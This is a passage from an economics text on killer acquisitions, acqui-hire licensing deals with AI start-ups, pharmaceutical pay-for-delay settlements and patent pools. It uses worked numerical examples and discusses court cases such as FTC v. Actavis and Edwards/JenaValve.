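A firm might also join a research venture to keep a rival from starting its own project. Critics have accused Boeing of doing this to Airbus. In the early 1990s, Boeing's 747 was the largest airliner on sale, and Airbus, then a consortium of four European manufacturers, was considering a larger one. In January 1993, Boeing and the Airbus partner companies began a joint study of whether a larger airliner would be worth building. They abandoned the study in July 1995. Boeing doubted that airlines would buy enough of the planes to cover the development cost, estimated at about $15 billion.

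Boeing had a motive to stall, because it had the top of the market to itself as long as nobody built a larger aircraft, and a feasibility study was cheap. But the study could delay Airbus only if the Europeans held back their own work while it continued. Airbus announced plans for its own aircraft, the A3XX, in June 1994, more than a year before the joint study ended. It did not commit to building the aircraft, by then renamed the A380, until December 2000, so most of the wait came after the study was over.

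Boeing then proposed larger versions of the 747 in 1996 and dropped them in January 1997, citing weak demand. It may have had real doubts about demand, or it may have been trying to discourage a rival from entering. Doubts about the market turned out to be reasonable, since Airbus ended production of the A380 in 2021 after delivering 251, far fewer than it had hoped to sell. Boeing may have welcomed a delay, but the dates suggest that the joint study caused only a short one, if any.

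## What happens to competing projects when one rival buys another?

After their joint study with Boeing ended, the Airbus partners still owned their project and could continue it. If Boeing had bought the project, Boeing could have closed it. In the illustrative race between two firms, the joint owner kept both projects open, but neither firm had a product on sale yet. An owner that already sells a competing product has more reason to close the new project, because the new product would take sales from the old one if it succeeded.

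Questcor, an American drug maker, had a monopoly with Acthar, a treatment for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013, it bought the US rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two US antitrust agencies, sued, and in 2017 Questcor's parent paid $100 million to settle. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) opens with this case and estimates how common such purchases are.

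### When closing a project pays

The market from the licensing examples shows why a firm might do this. With unit costs of 20, a single seller earns 1,600, while two sellers earn 711 each. Suppose a start-up is developing a product identical to the established firm's. The start-up has an even chance of success and still has to spend 100. Its expected profit is 356 before that cost and 256 after it, so it would continue the project.

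The established firm would gain nothing from a second, identical product, so if it owned the project, it would close it and save the 100. It would also avoid a 50% chance of its profit falling from 1,600 to 711, an expected loss of 444. Any purchase price between 256 and 444 therefore makes both firms better off. Together they gain 189, while consumers lose 311 on average because the product's price would stay at 60 instead of having a 50% chance of falling to 46.7.

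If the new product is different from the old one, whether the owner finishes it depends on the remaining cost. Suppose a new drug would earn 800 for an independent firm but add only 300 to the established firm's profit, because many of its buyers would otherwise have bought the old drug. With a 50% chance of success, the independent firm would spend up to 400 to finish the drug, and the established firm up to 150. If the established firm's experience raised the chance to 80%, it would spend up to 240. It would still close a project that needed another 250, even though the independent firm would have finished it.

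Cunningham and colleagues draw two predictions from a general version of this argument. An established firm with many competitors loses less from a new product, because the product takes sales from its competitors too. A firm whose patent is about to expire also has less to protect, since cheap copies will soon take its profits. Killer acquisitions should therefore be most common where the buyer has few competitors and many years left on its patent. If there are several established firms, each may hope that another will pay to remove the newcomer. In the model, though, the chance that one of them buys it still rises with the number of possible buyers.

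### Evidence from 16,000 drug projects

Drug development is a good place to test this theory because projects pass through standard stages, and a commercial database follows each one even when its owner changes. Cunningham and colleagues tracked 16,015 projects that 4,637 firms started between 1989 and 2010. For about 22% of the projects, another firm bought the company that had started them. Nearly a quarter of these purchased projects overlapped with the buyer's work, meaning that the buyer already had a drug or project that treated the same condition through the same biological mechanism.

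Firms rarely announce that they have dropped a drug, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for signs of activity in each year, such as a new trial or patent application. They estimate that after a purchase, 13.4% of overlapping projects showed such activity in a given year, which is 23.4% lower than the 17.5% rate for non-overlapping ones. The two groups had similar records in the three years before the purchase, so the overlapping projects do not seem to have been failing already.

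Most of the difference came from projects that stopped for good after the purchase. Among projects that showed any activity afterward, the overlapping ones did about as well as the others. The drop also appeared mainly in markets with few competing drugs, as the theory predicts. In those markets, overlapping projects were 36% less likely to show activity than other purchased projects, while more crowded markets showed no significant difference. The results on patent expiry also support the theory, but the sample is small and the estimate changes greatly with the statistical controls.

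Cunningham and colleagues estimate the number of killer acquisitions by assuming that some buyers of overlapping projects always close them and that the rest continue them at the normal rate of 17.5%. The first group must then make up 23.4% of overlapping purchases to bring the average continuation rate down to 13.4%. Since 22.7% of all purchased projects overlap, killer acquisitions come to 5.3% of purchases, or about 46 a year. If the normal rate is 19.9%, the figure they use for projects nobody bought, the share is 7.4%, or 63 a year. Both estimates assume that killer acquisitions explain the whole gap in continuation rates, and the researchers did not identify the individual deals.

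Cunningham and colleagues tested several other explanations. The drop was even larger among companies with just one project, where the buyer could not have been keeping the best of several. Buyers did not seem to want the technology or the scientists either, since their later drugs were no more chemically similar to the ones they had closed, and only 22% of the inventors went to work for them. Buyers also paid no less for overlapping companies, though one would expect lower prices if they were picking up failed projects.

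The study also found that overlapping deals clustered just below the size at which US companies usually have to notify the authorities before a purchase. Other deals did not, which suggests that some buyers wanted to avoid a review. Of the drugs in deals just below the threshold, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% just above it. Those percentages match one launch among 56 projects and six among 66, so only a few drugs account for the difference, and it is weaker evidence than the clustering.

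### Did the buyers mean to suppress competition?

A buyer with a similar drug knows the biology well and may recognise a weak project sooner than other firms would. It would then close more overlapping projects even if it did not want to suppress competition. This explanation is hard to rule out, though it does not easily explain why the drop was concentrated in markets with few competitors.

ITIF, a Washington think tank, objects in its *Comments to the FTC on Pharmaceutical Consolidation and Competition* (2021) that the theory overlooks buyers who combine complementary technologies to open new markets. This is a fair point about purchases in general, but buyers continued fewer projects when the drugs overlapped, and they should have continued more if the benefits of combining them were large.

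In *Ex-post evaluation*, a study for the European Commission, Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues (2024) started with 6,315 drug deals from 2014 to 2018, including licences and research partnerships as well as purchases. They could tell what 3,193 of the deals covered, and 240 of these brought closely competing projects together. In 89 of the 240 (2.8% of the 3,193), one of the projects later stopped without a clear technical or safety reason. Some of the 89 may have innocent explanations, but Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that public information is usually not enough to tell, and that investigators would need companies' internal documents.

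### Starting a project in order to sell it

Even if some buyers close good projects, banning such purchases could mean that fewer projects start. Barnett argues in *“Killer Acquisitions” Reexamined* (2024) that the prospect of a sale helps start-ups raise money for research and gives them access to the services they need to bring a product to market.

The prospect of a buyout can also attract firms that have nothing new to offer. Rasmusen (1988), in *Entry for Buyout*, showed that a firm may enter a market only because it expects the established firm to buy it out. Suppose a newcomer can enter the market above with an identical product by spending 750. It would earn only 711 by competing, so it would not enter if it could not sell itself. But the two firms would earn 1,600 under one owner and 1,422 as competitors. If they split the gain of 178 equally, the newcomer sells itself for 800 and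 makes a profit of 50. Customers then pay the same price as before it entered, and the 750 spent on entry is wasted.

Established firms sometimes build spare capacity to warn newcomers that they will face low prices. Rasmusen found that this can instead encourage them to enter, probably because fierce competition makes a buyout more valuable to the established firm. He also found that entering a market in order to be bought out is less attractive when there are several established firms or several possible entrants. An established firm gains little from buying one newcomer if another will soon replace it.

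It is hard to observe whether firms enter a market in order to be bought. Pesendorfer (2005), in *Mergers under Entry*, notes that newcomers often enter toy making, which Mattel and Hasbro dominate, and that existing firms often buy them immediately. Some newcomers may have planned to sell from the start, while others may have wanted to stay but found they couldn't compete.

When a newcomer has a useful invention to offer, banning a monopolist from buying it out affects research by both firms. *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond* (Letina, Schmutzler and Seibel, 2024) begins with a simple example in which the two firms each choose how hard to search for an invention. If buyouts are illegal, the chance that at least one firm succeeds is about 11.8%. If buyouts are legal and the newcomer gets the whole gain from a sale, it works harder and the chance rises to about 14.6%. If the monopolist gets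 the whole gain, it does less research and the chance falls to 11.6%.

In their main model, firms also choose which approaches to try, and a ban never makes the invention more likely. It leads the monopolist to do more research, but only on approaches the newcomer is already trying, so the extra work adds no new way to succeed.

Letina and colleagues find that the effect of banning such purchases depends on what the monopolist would have done with the invention. If the monopolist would have shelved it, a ban always reduces the chance of success, because the newcomer tries the widest range of approaches in this case and a ban removes its prospect of a sale. If the monopolist would have put the invention on the market, a ban sometimes has no effect on the chance of success, and customers gain from the competition. The case for a ban can therefore be clearer for purchases that do not shut a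 project down. They think a ban is most likely to be worthwhile when the newcomer has little bargaining power and the monopolist would still earn good profits under competition.

### Two deals over Pompe disease

Regulators usually have to judge a purchase before they know what the buyer will do with the rival's project. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, forbids purchases that may substantially reduce competition. It is harder to apply when the competing products are not yet on sale.

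Genzyme, an American biotechnology company, bought its rival Novazyme in 2001. Both were developing an enzyme to treat Pompe disease, a rare inherited disorder that weakens the muscles and usually killed affected babies in their first years. No treatment had been approved, and no other company was close to having one. The FTC investigated the purchase and closed the investigation in January 2004 without taking action.

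Its chairman, Timothy Muris, argued that neither economic theory nor evidence showed that fewer research projects generally meant less innovation. The agency therefore needed evidence that this purchase had slowed the research, and he saw none. Novazyme had not yet tested its enzyme in people, and Genzyme could now compare the candidates and concentrate on the best. Genzyme had also put Novazyme's chief executive, John Crowley, in charge of its Pompe research, and his two children with the disease gave him a strong reason to work quickly.

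Commissioner Mozelle Thompson dissented. In the US, the first company to win approval for a drug for a rare disease usually gets seven years without competition from the same drug. Thompson argued that this prospect had given both companies a strong reason to race, and that the purchase removed it. He thought the FTC should presume that a merger between the only two competitors was harmful unless the companies could show otherwise.

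Genzyme compared the enzymes, chose one of its own and dropped Novazyme's. US regulators approved Genzyme's enzyme in 2006 under the name Myozyme. This was probably not a killer acquisition, because although Genzyme closed the project it had bought, it had no Pompe drug on sale to protect and it brought one to market. Thompson had a different concern, that a company without a rival might still finish later than two racing companies would have. Nobody can tell from this case alone whether Genzyme did.

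Sanofi, the French drug maker, acquired its Pompe disease business when it bought Genzyme in 2011. In May 2023, it agreed to pay Maze Therapeutics $150 million upfront, and up to $600 million later, for an exclusive licence to an experimental Pompe drug. Patients could take the drug by mouth, whereas Sanofi's treatments required regular infusions. The FTC moved to block the deal in December 2023, arguing that Sanofi was removing a threat to its monopoly, and Sanofi gave up the licence.

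Merger law applied even though Sanofi was licensing Maze's drug, not buying the company. An exclusive licence stops anyone else from developing and selling the drug, so it can have the same effect as buying the project. The case against Sanofi was also stronger than the case against Genzyme, because Sanofi already earned money from treatments that the new drug might replace. In May 2024, the Japanese company Shionogi licensed the drug for the same upfront payment that Sanofi had offered. Shionogi had no Pompe treatment to protect, so it had more reason to finish the project. Other start-ups may not find such a partner, particularly if only an established competitor has the skills to develop their product.

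### Edwards and JenaValve

Sanofi withdrew, so no court ruled on the deal. In January 2026, a court blocked a merger between two makers of heart valves that were still in trials. Weil's *FTC’s first successful judicial challenge to a pipeline-to-pipeline merger* describes it as the first time the FTC had persuaded a court to block a merger because of competing products that were years from approval.

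Edwards Lifesciences agreed in July 2024 to buy JenaValve for $945 million. JenaValve was testing a valve for aortic regurgitation, in which blood leaks back into the heart. Doctors insert the valve through a catheter, so it could help patients too frail for open-heart surgery, the only approved treatment. One day before signing, Edwards had agreed to buy JC Medical, the only other company testing such a valve in the US. JenaValve did not know about that purchase, which was too small to require advance notice to antitrust authorities.

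Judge Rudolph Contreras defined the market as the research, development and sale of these valves in the United States, even though none was on sale. He excluded surgery because it is far more invasive and doctors use it for different patients. Clifford Chance's *Edwards/JenaValve* explains that he also excluded foreign developers because none had begun US trials and approval takes five to seven years. This left Edwards and JenaValve as the only two companies in the market.

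In most merger cases, the FTC can use market shares to create a presumption of harm, which the companies have to rebut. Contreras did not allow this for products with no sales, because the link between the number of competitors and innovation is uncertain. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Win Clarifies Antitrust Enforcement in Development Pipeline Deals* (2026), he cited Muris's warning, in a statement on Genzyme, that the presumption would often block mergers likely to speed up innovation.

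The FTC won because it had direct evidence that the two projects were competing. Internal documents and testimony showed that the companies sped up their trials in response to each other and competed over valve sizes and the range of patients they could treat. Edwards argued that it would still have good reasons to develop its own valve. Contreras replied that the important question was whether Edwards would have enough reason to develop both valves if it owned both. He concluded that the merger would probably reduce innovation, and also cited evidence that Edwards expected to charge a premium price if it owned both valves.

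Edwards also argued that JenaValve was short of money and had limited manufacturing capacity. The judge thought JenaValve could still compete, and noted that other buyers were interested. He granted a preliminary injunction, so he decided only that the FTC was likely to win. The companies then abandoned the deal.

Contreras and Muris both wanted evidence about the particular companies involved. But Novazyme's enzyme had not reached human trials, while both valves had. Contreras expected the valves to be on the market within a few years. Contreras's reasoning may be less useful for challenging a purchase earlier in development, when the projects have had little time to influence each other.

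### Licences that come with the staff

Several large technology companies have hired most of an AI start-up's research team and licensed its technology without buying the company. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Inflection had built the chatbot Pi and trained its own large language models. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to use those models.

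Inflection kept its name and technology and could license its models to others, but it had lost most of the people who could improve them. It turned to selling AI tools to businesses, and by late 2024 its new chief executive said it was no longer competing to build the most advanced models. Much of its former team continued similar research at Microsoft, where Suleyman's division released its own language model in August 2025.

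Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a similar deal in December 2025 with Groq, which designed chips for running trained AI models. Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology and hired some of Groq's employees, including both its founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq kept its cloud computing service under a new chief executive. In March 2026, Nvidia announced a processor based on Groq's design, so it had continued at least part of the research. It could still decide how closely the new chips would compete with its existing ones.

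The drug studies are only a limited guide to these two AI deals. Truth on the Market's *Killer Acquisitions* points out that the original evidence did not cover digital markets, where policymakers have been especially keen on the idea. Most inventors in the drug study did not join the buyer, whereas hiring the researchers was central to both AI deals. A killer acquisition in the strict sense therefore seems less likely, but the public can lose an independent competitor even if its researchers keep working. The high price Nvidia paid for Groq does not show its motive, since it might have wanted better technology, protection from a competitor or both.

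These deals can also avoid advance review, because hiring people and taking a non-exclusive licence usually does not require notification in the US. A full merger, such as the one OpenAI's board proposed to Anthropic in 2023, normally would. Authorities can still investigate afterwards, and the FTC reportedly began asking in 2024 whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid review.

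In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, because Microsoft had acquired the team and its know-how. It then cleared the deal, finding that Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but dropped its review that month. The EU's highest court had just ruled that national authorities could not ask the Commission to review deals they had no power to review themselves, so the countries that had asked withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority concluded in November that it could not review the deal either, because Inflection had too little business in the country.

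In January 2026, shortly after the Groq deal, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency would examine whether companies were using such arrangements to escape merger review. No regulator appears to have forced Microsoft or Nvidia to reverse its deal. Reversing one would be difficult because a regulator cannot make researchers return to their old employer, though it can make a company sell a laboratory or a patent.

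## Why did drug makers pay rivals to stay out, and how did the law respond?

A company can avoid competing with a rival by buying it, hiring its staff, or paying it to delay entering the market. When a patent owner pays a rival to delay as part of settling a lawsuit, lawyers call the deal a pay-for-delay settlement. They also call it a reverse payment, because in other patent settlements the money usually goes from the accused infringer to the patent owner.

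### Why generic makers challenge patents

Most known cases involve prescription drugs. In the United States they arise under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, which the Supreme Court explained in *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). A generic is a copy of a brand-name drug with the same active ingredient, and its maker can win approval without repeating the original trials. If a patent still covers the drug, the generic maker can declare that the patent is invalid or that its copy does not infringe it. The act treats this declaration as an infringement, so the patent owner can sue before the generic maker has sold anything. If the owner sues within 45 days, the regulator usually has to withhold approval for 30 months.

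The first company to file such a challenge can earn 180 days as the only generic on the market, which may be worth several hundred million dollars. It also risks little in a lawsuit because it has sold nothing and so owes no damages. The patent owner could lose its monopoly, so it has far more reason to pay for a settlement.

When an owner pays one challenger, the act makes others less likely to ask for the same. Later challengers cannot get the 180 days, and they face a 30-month wait. They must usually also wait until the first filer has used up its 180 days, so delaying the first filer can delay everyone. Chief Justice John Roberts, who dissented in Actavis, doubted that this protected owners much. Companies that file on the same first day share the exclusive period, and in 2005 the average drug had 11 such filers.

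### An illustrative settlement

Suppose a drug's patent has ten years left and a court has a 50% chance of upholding it. The owner earns 100 a year as a monopolist. If the challenger enters, the owner earns 40 a year and the challenger 20. Each side's outside option is to litigate. If we ignore interest, legal fees and the length of the trial, litigation has an expected value of 700 to the owner (half of 1,000 plus half of 400) and 100 to the challenger (half of 200).

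If the challenger stays out for all ten years, the owner earns 1,000. The owner can pay up to 300 for this, and the challenger should accept anything over 100. The payment could therefore exceed the 200 that the challenger would earn by winning in court. Together they gain 200, because competition would have cut their combined profit by 40 a year for an expected five years. Buyers lose those five years of lower prices.

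| Chance that the court upholds the patent | Litigation is worth to owner | Litigation is worth to challenger | Payments that suit both | Expected years of competition lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 970 | 10 | 10 to 30 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 700 | 100 | 100 to 300 | 5 |
| 5% | 430 | 190 | 190 to 570 | 9.5 |

The firms gain most from settling when the patent is weakest. A settlement can preserve a full monopoly even if the patent has only a 5% chance of being upheld.

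Without a payment, the firms could bargain only over the date of entry. If each had a 50% chance of winning at trial, then ignoring trial costs, the owner would refuse any date before the end of year five and the challenger any date after it. If a trial would cost each of them 30, both would accept any date between 4.5 and 6.5 years. Settlements without payments can therefore also be somewhat worse for buyers than a trial, but the firms' opposing interests limit the delay.

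### Shapiro's test

Shapiro (2003), in *Antitrust Limits to Patent Settlements*, proposed that a settlement must leave consumers at least as well off as continuing the lawsuit would have. In the example, a settlement passes this test if the challenger can enter by the end of year five. If the challenger would have had to wait two years for a judgment, the limit is 2 + 0.5 × 8, or six years.

The test follows from how Shapiro describes a patent in the 2001 working paper that preceded the article. He calls it a partial or probabilistic property right, because it only lets the owner sue and the owner may lose. On this view, an owner with a 50% chance of winning is not entitled to the profits of one who is certain to win. Shapiro concludes that, in a simple case like this one, a bare cash payment larger than the legal costs it saves is a clear sign of harm, since the owner would not pay it without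 expecting the rival to enter later in return.

More complicated deals can include a payment and still pass. In the market from the licensing examples, where both firms have a unit cost of 20, the price is 60 with one seller and 46.7 with two. Suppose litigation is equally likely to lead to either price. If the owner instead licensed the challenger immediately at a royalty of 18.6 a unit, the price would be 52.9 for certain. Buyers would do as well as they would on average in court, and the firms would earn a total of 1,549 instead of an average of 1,511. But the challenger would keep only 204 after the royalty, compared with the 356 it could expect from litigation, so it would not sign unless the owner paid it at least 152. The same kind of contract, with a higher royalty and a larger payment, could restore the monopoly price, so a court would need to examine all the terms together.

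### The case for letting patent owners settle

Before 2013, however, several appeals courts held that a settlement was generally legal if it kept the challenger out no longer than the patent would have, provided the lawsuit was genuine and the owner had not obtained the patent by fraud. In the example, even ten years of exclusion would have passed this test, however likely the patent owner was to lose in court.

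Roberts defended this view in his dissent. He argued that a patent is either valid or invalid, and that the parties' uncertainty does not change that. If it is valid, the owner is paying a competitor to respect a right the government has already granted, and buyers lose nothing they were entitled to. He added that judging the settlement by its effect on competition would force companies to argue about the patent again, when they had settled to end that argument.

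Longer exclusion also raises the reward for inventing a drug, which is why patents exist. But the payments are a poor way to provide that reward, because the firms gain most when courts would probably strike the patent down. In the table, they together gain 20 when the patent is strong and 380 when it is very weak.

### FTC v. Actavis

The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay. Actavis and another company, Paddock, had applied to sell generic versions, and a third, Par, had partnered with Paddock. All three settled with Solvay in 2006. Actavis agreed to keep its generic off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and to promote AndroGel to doctors. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, plus a total of $60 million to Par and $12 million to Paddock. The companies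 said the payments were for services, but the FTC argued that the services were worth little.

The Court ruled 5 to 3 in 2013 that the FTC could pursue its case. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the majority, rejected the argument that a settlement is safe from antitrust challenge because it stays within the patent's term, since the lawsuit was about whether the patent gave Solvay any right to exclude these companies. He also refused the FTC's request to presume such payments illegal. He said courts should instead judge each payment under the rule of reason, considering its size, the legal costs it saves, any services it pays for and any other justification.

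Breyer thought courts could usually do this without deciding whether the patent was valid, because a large unexplained payment suggests that the owner doubts it. The example partly supports him. An owner who cares only about average profit and pays 150 must think it has at least a 25% chance of losing, since losing would cost it 600. Roberts replied that an owner 95% sure of winning might pay a lot to remove the remaining risk. That owner's expected loss is only 30, so a payment of 150 would be five times as large. A small company with one drug might pay that much, but Shapiro considers it reasonable to assume that large listed companies do not pay extra to avoid risk.

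Roberts also warned that companies settle more easily when they have more to trade. Suppose the owner thinks its patent has a 70% chance of surviving a trial and the challenger thinks 50%. The owner will not accept entry before year seven, and the challenger will not accept entry after year five, so they cannot agree on a date alone. A payment can make a deal possible, but only if entry moves to year eight or later, which is worse for buyers than the outcome either firm expects from a trial.

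His remaining objection was that generic makers would bring fewer challenges if they had no prospect of a cash payment. This is probably true, but a challenger that sues only to collect a payment does buyers little good. Such a challenger resembles the firms in Rasmusen's model that enter a market in order to be bought out.

### Payments without cash

After Actavis, companies had reason to pay in less obvious ways. The most common was a promise not to sell an authorized generic, which is the brand-name company's own drug sold under a generic label. The 180-day rule keeps out other generic makers but not the brand's owner, so the promise lets the first filer charge more and keep more of the market. It can be worth more to the challenger than it costs the owner, because two competing generics earn less in total than one. Buyers may pay more because generic entry comes later and generic prices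 are then higher.

Drug makers argued that such a promise was only an exclusive licence, which patent law allows. A federal appeals court rejected this defence in 2015, in a case about the epilepsy drug Lamictal, and other courts have followed. Schildkraut (2018), in *Actavis, Authorized Generics, and the Future of Antitrust Law*, criticises the original decision for casting doubt on basic antitrust methods and treats these later cases as extending its logic.

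The FTC won such a case against Impax, which had delayed a generic opioid for more than two years under a settlement with Endo. In return, Endo promised not to sell an authorized generic, and to compensate Impax if the market shrank because Endo moved patients to a new version of the drug. The payments were worth about $100 million, according to Endpoints News' *Fifth Circuit sides with FTC in major pay-for-delay settlement case*.

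Companies can also make the payment through a separate business deal. AbbVie, which later owned AndroGel, settled with Teva and agreed to supply it with a generic version of another drug. An appeals court revived the FTC's challenge to that arrangement. Citeline's *AndroGel $448M Pay-For-Delay Disgorgement Spiked On Appeal* reports that the court also cancelled a $448 million award. Jenner & Block's *Recent Rulings Highlight Risk to Japanese Drugmakers in Settling Pharmaceutical Litigations* describes a May 2024 ruling in which another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over side deals between Forest and several generic makers. Buyers who sue must show more than the fact that a settlement and a business deal happened together, since the generic maker may have given fair value in the deal.

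Buyers who prove that a payment was unjustified must also show that it delayed competition. In 2014, a jury found that AstraZeneca had made a large and unjustified payment over the heartburn drug Nexium, but the buyers lost because the jury did not find that a generic would have arrived sooner without it.

Private plaintiffs won their first jury verdict in May 2026, against the Japanese drug maker Takeda. Its 2014 settlement with Par kept a generic version of Amitiza, a constipation drug, off the market until January 2021. The alleged payment, according to National Law Review's *Lessons From Landmark Jury Verdict in Amitiza Reverse Payment Antitrust Case*, came through a royalty. Par would give Takeda half its gross profits from the generic, but only 15% if one more generic appeared and nothing if two did. Takeda kept the right to sell an authorized generic, but doing so would have cut its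 royalty. The jury found that Takeda had implicitly agreed not to sell one, and that a generic would have launched in April 2018 without the settlement.

The jury awarded about $885 million. A&O Shearman's *Amitiza Pay-for-Delay Verdict* (2026) notes that most of this will triple automatically if the court enters judgment. Takeda argued that Par lacked regulatory approval, and that without the settlement patients would still have no generic because the patent runs until October 2027. Takeda plans to appeal, so the verdict may not stand. Berg's *Teva, AbbVie To Face Trial Over Niaspan Pay-For-Delay Claims* (2026) reports that another old dispute, between buyers and the makers of the cholesterol drug Niaspan, also moved towards trial in October 2026.

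### How common and how costly?

The FTC's *Pay-for-Delay* (2010) estimated that these settlements cost American buyers $3.5 billion a year. Its staff predicted that each year's new settlements would cover brand-name drugs with about $3.2 billion in annual sales. They assumed that generic competition eventually saves buyers 77% and that payments delay it by 17 months, or 1.42 years. Multiplying the three numbers gives $3.5 billion. Other plausible assumptions about the length of delay and the number of settlements gave estimates from $0.6 billion to $7.5 billion.

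The weakest part of the calculation is the 17 months, the average difference in waiting time between settlements with payments and those without. Some of that difference would have existed anyway if companies tended to make payments over patents that had longer to run. The estimate also measures what buyers would save, most of which is money that now goes to drug companies, so the loss to society as a whole is smaller.

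Settlement counts are firmer evidence that the law affects behaviour. Companies must file their settlements with the FTC. It found none that combined payment and delay in fiscal 2004, after an appeals court had ruled such deals automatically illegal. Another appeals court upheld one in 2005, and the FTC counted 3 that year, 14 the next and 19 in 2009. The number reached 28 of 156 settlements in 2011, according to the National Law Review, and 40 in 2012, according to IPWatchdog's *In FY 2012, Branded Drug Firms Increased the Use of Pay-for-Delay Settlements* (2013). Nearly half of those 40 included a promise not to sell an authorized generic.

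The FTC's count of pay-for-delay settlements fell after Actavis, to 14 of 170 settlements in fiscal 2015. Companies kept settling, which suggests they had not needed the payments to reach agreement. But the later counts may miss payments hidden in royalty terms like those in the Amitiza case, so the true decline was probably smaller.

### Europe and California

European authorities have been stricter. In 2013, the European Commission fined the Danish company Lundbeck €93.8 million for paying four groups of generic makers to delay their versions of its antidepressant citalopram. Lundbeck's patent on the drug had expired, but the company still held patents on ways of making it. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2021, treating the deals as harmful by their nature because the payments had no convincing explanation except that the companies preferred not to compete. The Commission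 therefore did not have to prove that generics would otherwise have arrived earlier, the point on which the Nexium buyers lost.

In 2014, the Commission fined the French company Servier €331 million over similar deals for its blood pressure drug perindopril. In one, Servier licensed the generic maker Krka to sell in seven countries, and Krka agreed to stay out of Servier's other European markets. A lower EU court accepted this as a normal licence in 2018. The Court of Justice overturned that part of the ruling in 2024, which means a licence in some countries can serve as payment for staying out of others.

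California went further than federal law in 2019 with AB 824. The law presumes a settlement illegal if a generic maker receives anything of value and agrees to limit its research, development, manufacturing, marketing or sales. The companies then have to justify the settlement. A trade group for generic makers sued, arguing that California was regulating deals made elsewhere. In 2025 a federal judge permanently barred the state from applying the law to settlements made outside California, so most drug companies can avoid it by settling in another state.

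### Delaying a product and stopping research

A patent owner that pays a generic maker to wait is sharing monopoly profits with a rival, as is a leader that pays a laggard to stop its research. But the generic already exists, and the dispute is over when its maker may sell it. Settling therefore saves the companies legal fees but no research costs. In the worked example, their entire gain of 200 comes from weaker competition. In the illustrative innovation race, the firms also gained by spending less on research, so a deal that stops research could have a benefit to weigh against the delay.

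Shapiro's test is also much harder to apply to a deal that stops research. A patent has an expiry date, and lawyers can estimate the chance that a court will uphold it. In the decade before a 2010 study that Roberts cites, generic makers won 82 such cases and lost 89, so the even odds in the example are realistic. Nobody has comparable figures for a single laboratory that may succeed next year, in ten years or never. After a settlement, the generic maker also still has a product it can launch on the agreed date, whereas a rival that has closed its laboratory may have nothing to launch when its promise expires.

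## Did patent pools end the deadlocks over sewing machines, aircraft and radio?

A generic drug maker can start selling once it wins its patent case, but in other industries one win may not be enough, because a product can be covered by patents that belong to several firms. Suppose one inventor patents a machine and another patents an improvement to it. Neither can sell the improved machine without the other's permission, and anyone else needs permission from both. Lawyers call these blocking patents.

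The owners can get around the problem by forming a patent pool, an agreement to license their patents as a package. Like an ex post licence, a pool comes too late to end the race for the inventions it covers, but it can end a legal deadlock over them. It can also affect the next race by changing what a new invention will earn and who may use it.

### Why separate owners charge too much

As an illustration, suppose that buyers want 1 − P units of a product at price P, and that making it requires two patents but costs nothing else. Manufacturers compete, so the price equals the total royalty. If one owner charges q, the other earns p(1 − p − q) by charging p, and it does best at

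p = (1 − q) / 2.

When both owners choose this way, each charges 1/3, so the product costs 2/3 and buyers take 1/3 of a unit. Each owner earns 1/9. A pool would charge 1/2 for both patents, sell 1/2 of a unit and earn 1/4, or 1/8 for each owner. Owners and buyers are both better off with the pool.

The separate owners charge too much because each ignores the income the other loses when a higher royalty reduces sales. More owners make this worse, since the total royalty with n owners is n/(n + 1). Four owners charge 4/5 in total and sell only 1/5 of a unit, less than half of what a pool would sell.

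A pool has the opposite effect if the patents are substitutes, meaning that either one is enough to make the product. Separate owners would undercut each other until the royalty was close to zero, and a pool would raise it to 1/2.

Many patents fall between these extremes, and Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole modelled them in *Efficient Patent Pools* (2004). In a simple version with two patents, leaving either one out of a product lowers its value to every buyer by d. An owner licensing separately cannot charge more than d, because manufacturers would then leave its patent out.

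| Value lost without one patent (d) | Total royalty, separate owners | Royalty charged by a pool | Each owner's income from the pool | Income from undercutting the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Patent is essential | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0 |

Antitrust officials rarely know d, but Lerner and Tirole showed that they may not need to if they require the pool to let its members also license their own patents independently. The last column of the table shows the effect. When d is 0.1, a member can offer its patent alone for just under 0.4, which manufacturers prefer to paying 0.5 for both. The member earns almost 0.2 instead of 0.125, so the pool's high price will not last. When d is 0.3, the member would have to charge less than 0.2 and would earn only 0.1, so it stays with the pool.

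In the example, the pool raises royalties below 0.25 and members gain by undercutting it, while above 0.25 the pool lowers royalties and members do not gain by undercutting it. Lerner and Tirole's basic model gives the same result for any number of equally important patents. The rule will be less effective if members avoid undercutting each other because they fear retaliation.

These calculations cover the price of existing patents. Lerner and Tirole also noted that members of a pool have less reason to invent around each other's patents, because they can already use them. Buyers may therefore benefit from lower royalties now but lose from slower improvement later.

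### The Sewing Machine Combination

Several people invented the parts of a practical sewing machine. Elias Howe's 1846 patent covered the use of a needle with its eye near the point and a shuttle carrying a second thread. The needle and shuttle together made a lockstitch, which does not unravel. Other inventors patented other parts that a practical machine needed.

Howe failed to find backers to manufacture his machine and began suing companies that sold similar ones. Mossoff recounts in *The Rise and Fall of the First American Patent Thicket* that Howe won his first trial in 1852 and that most manufacturers then agreed to pay him $25 a machine. I. M. Singer & Co. held out until July 1854, when it paid him $15,000 and accepted the same royalty.

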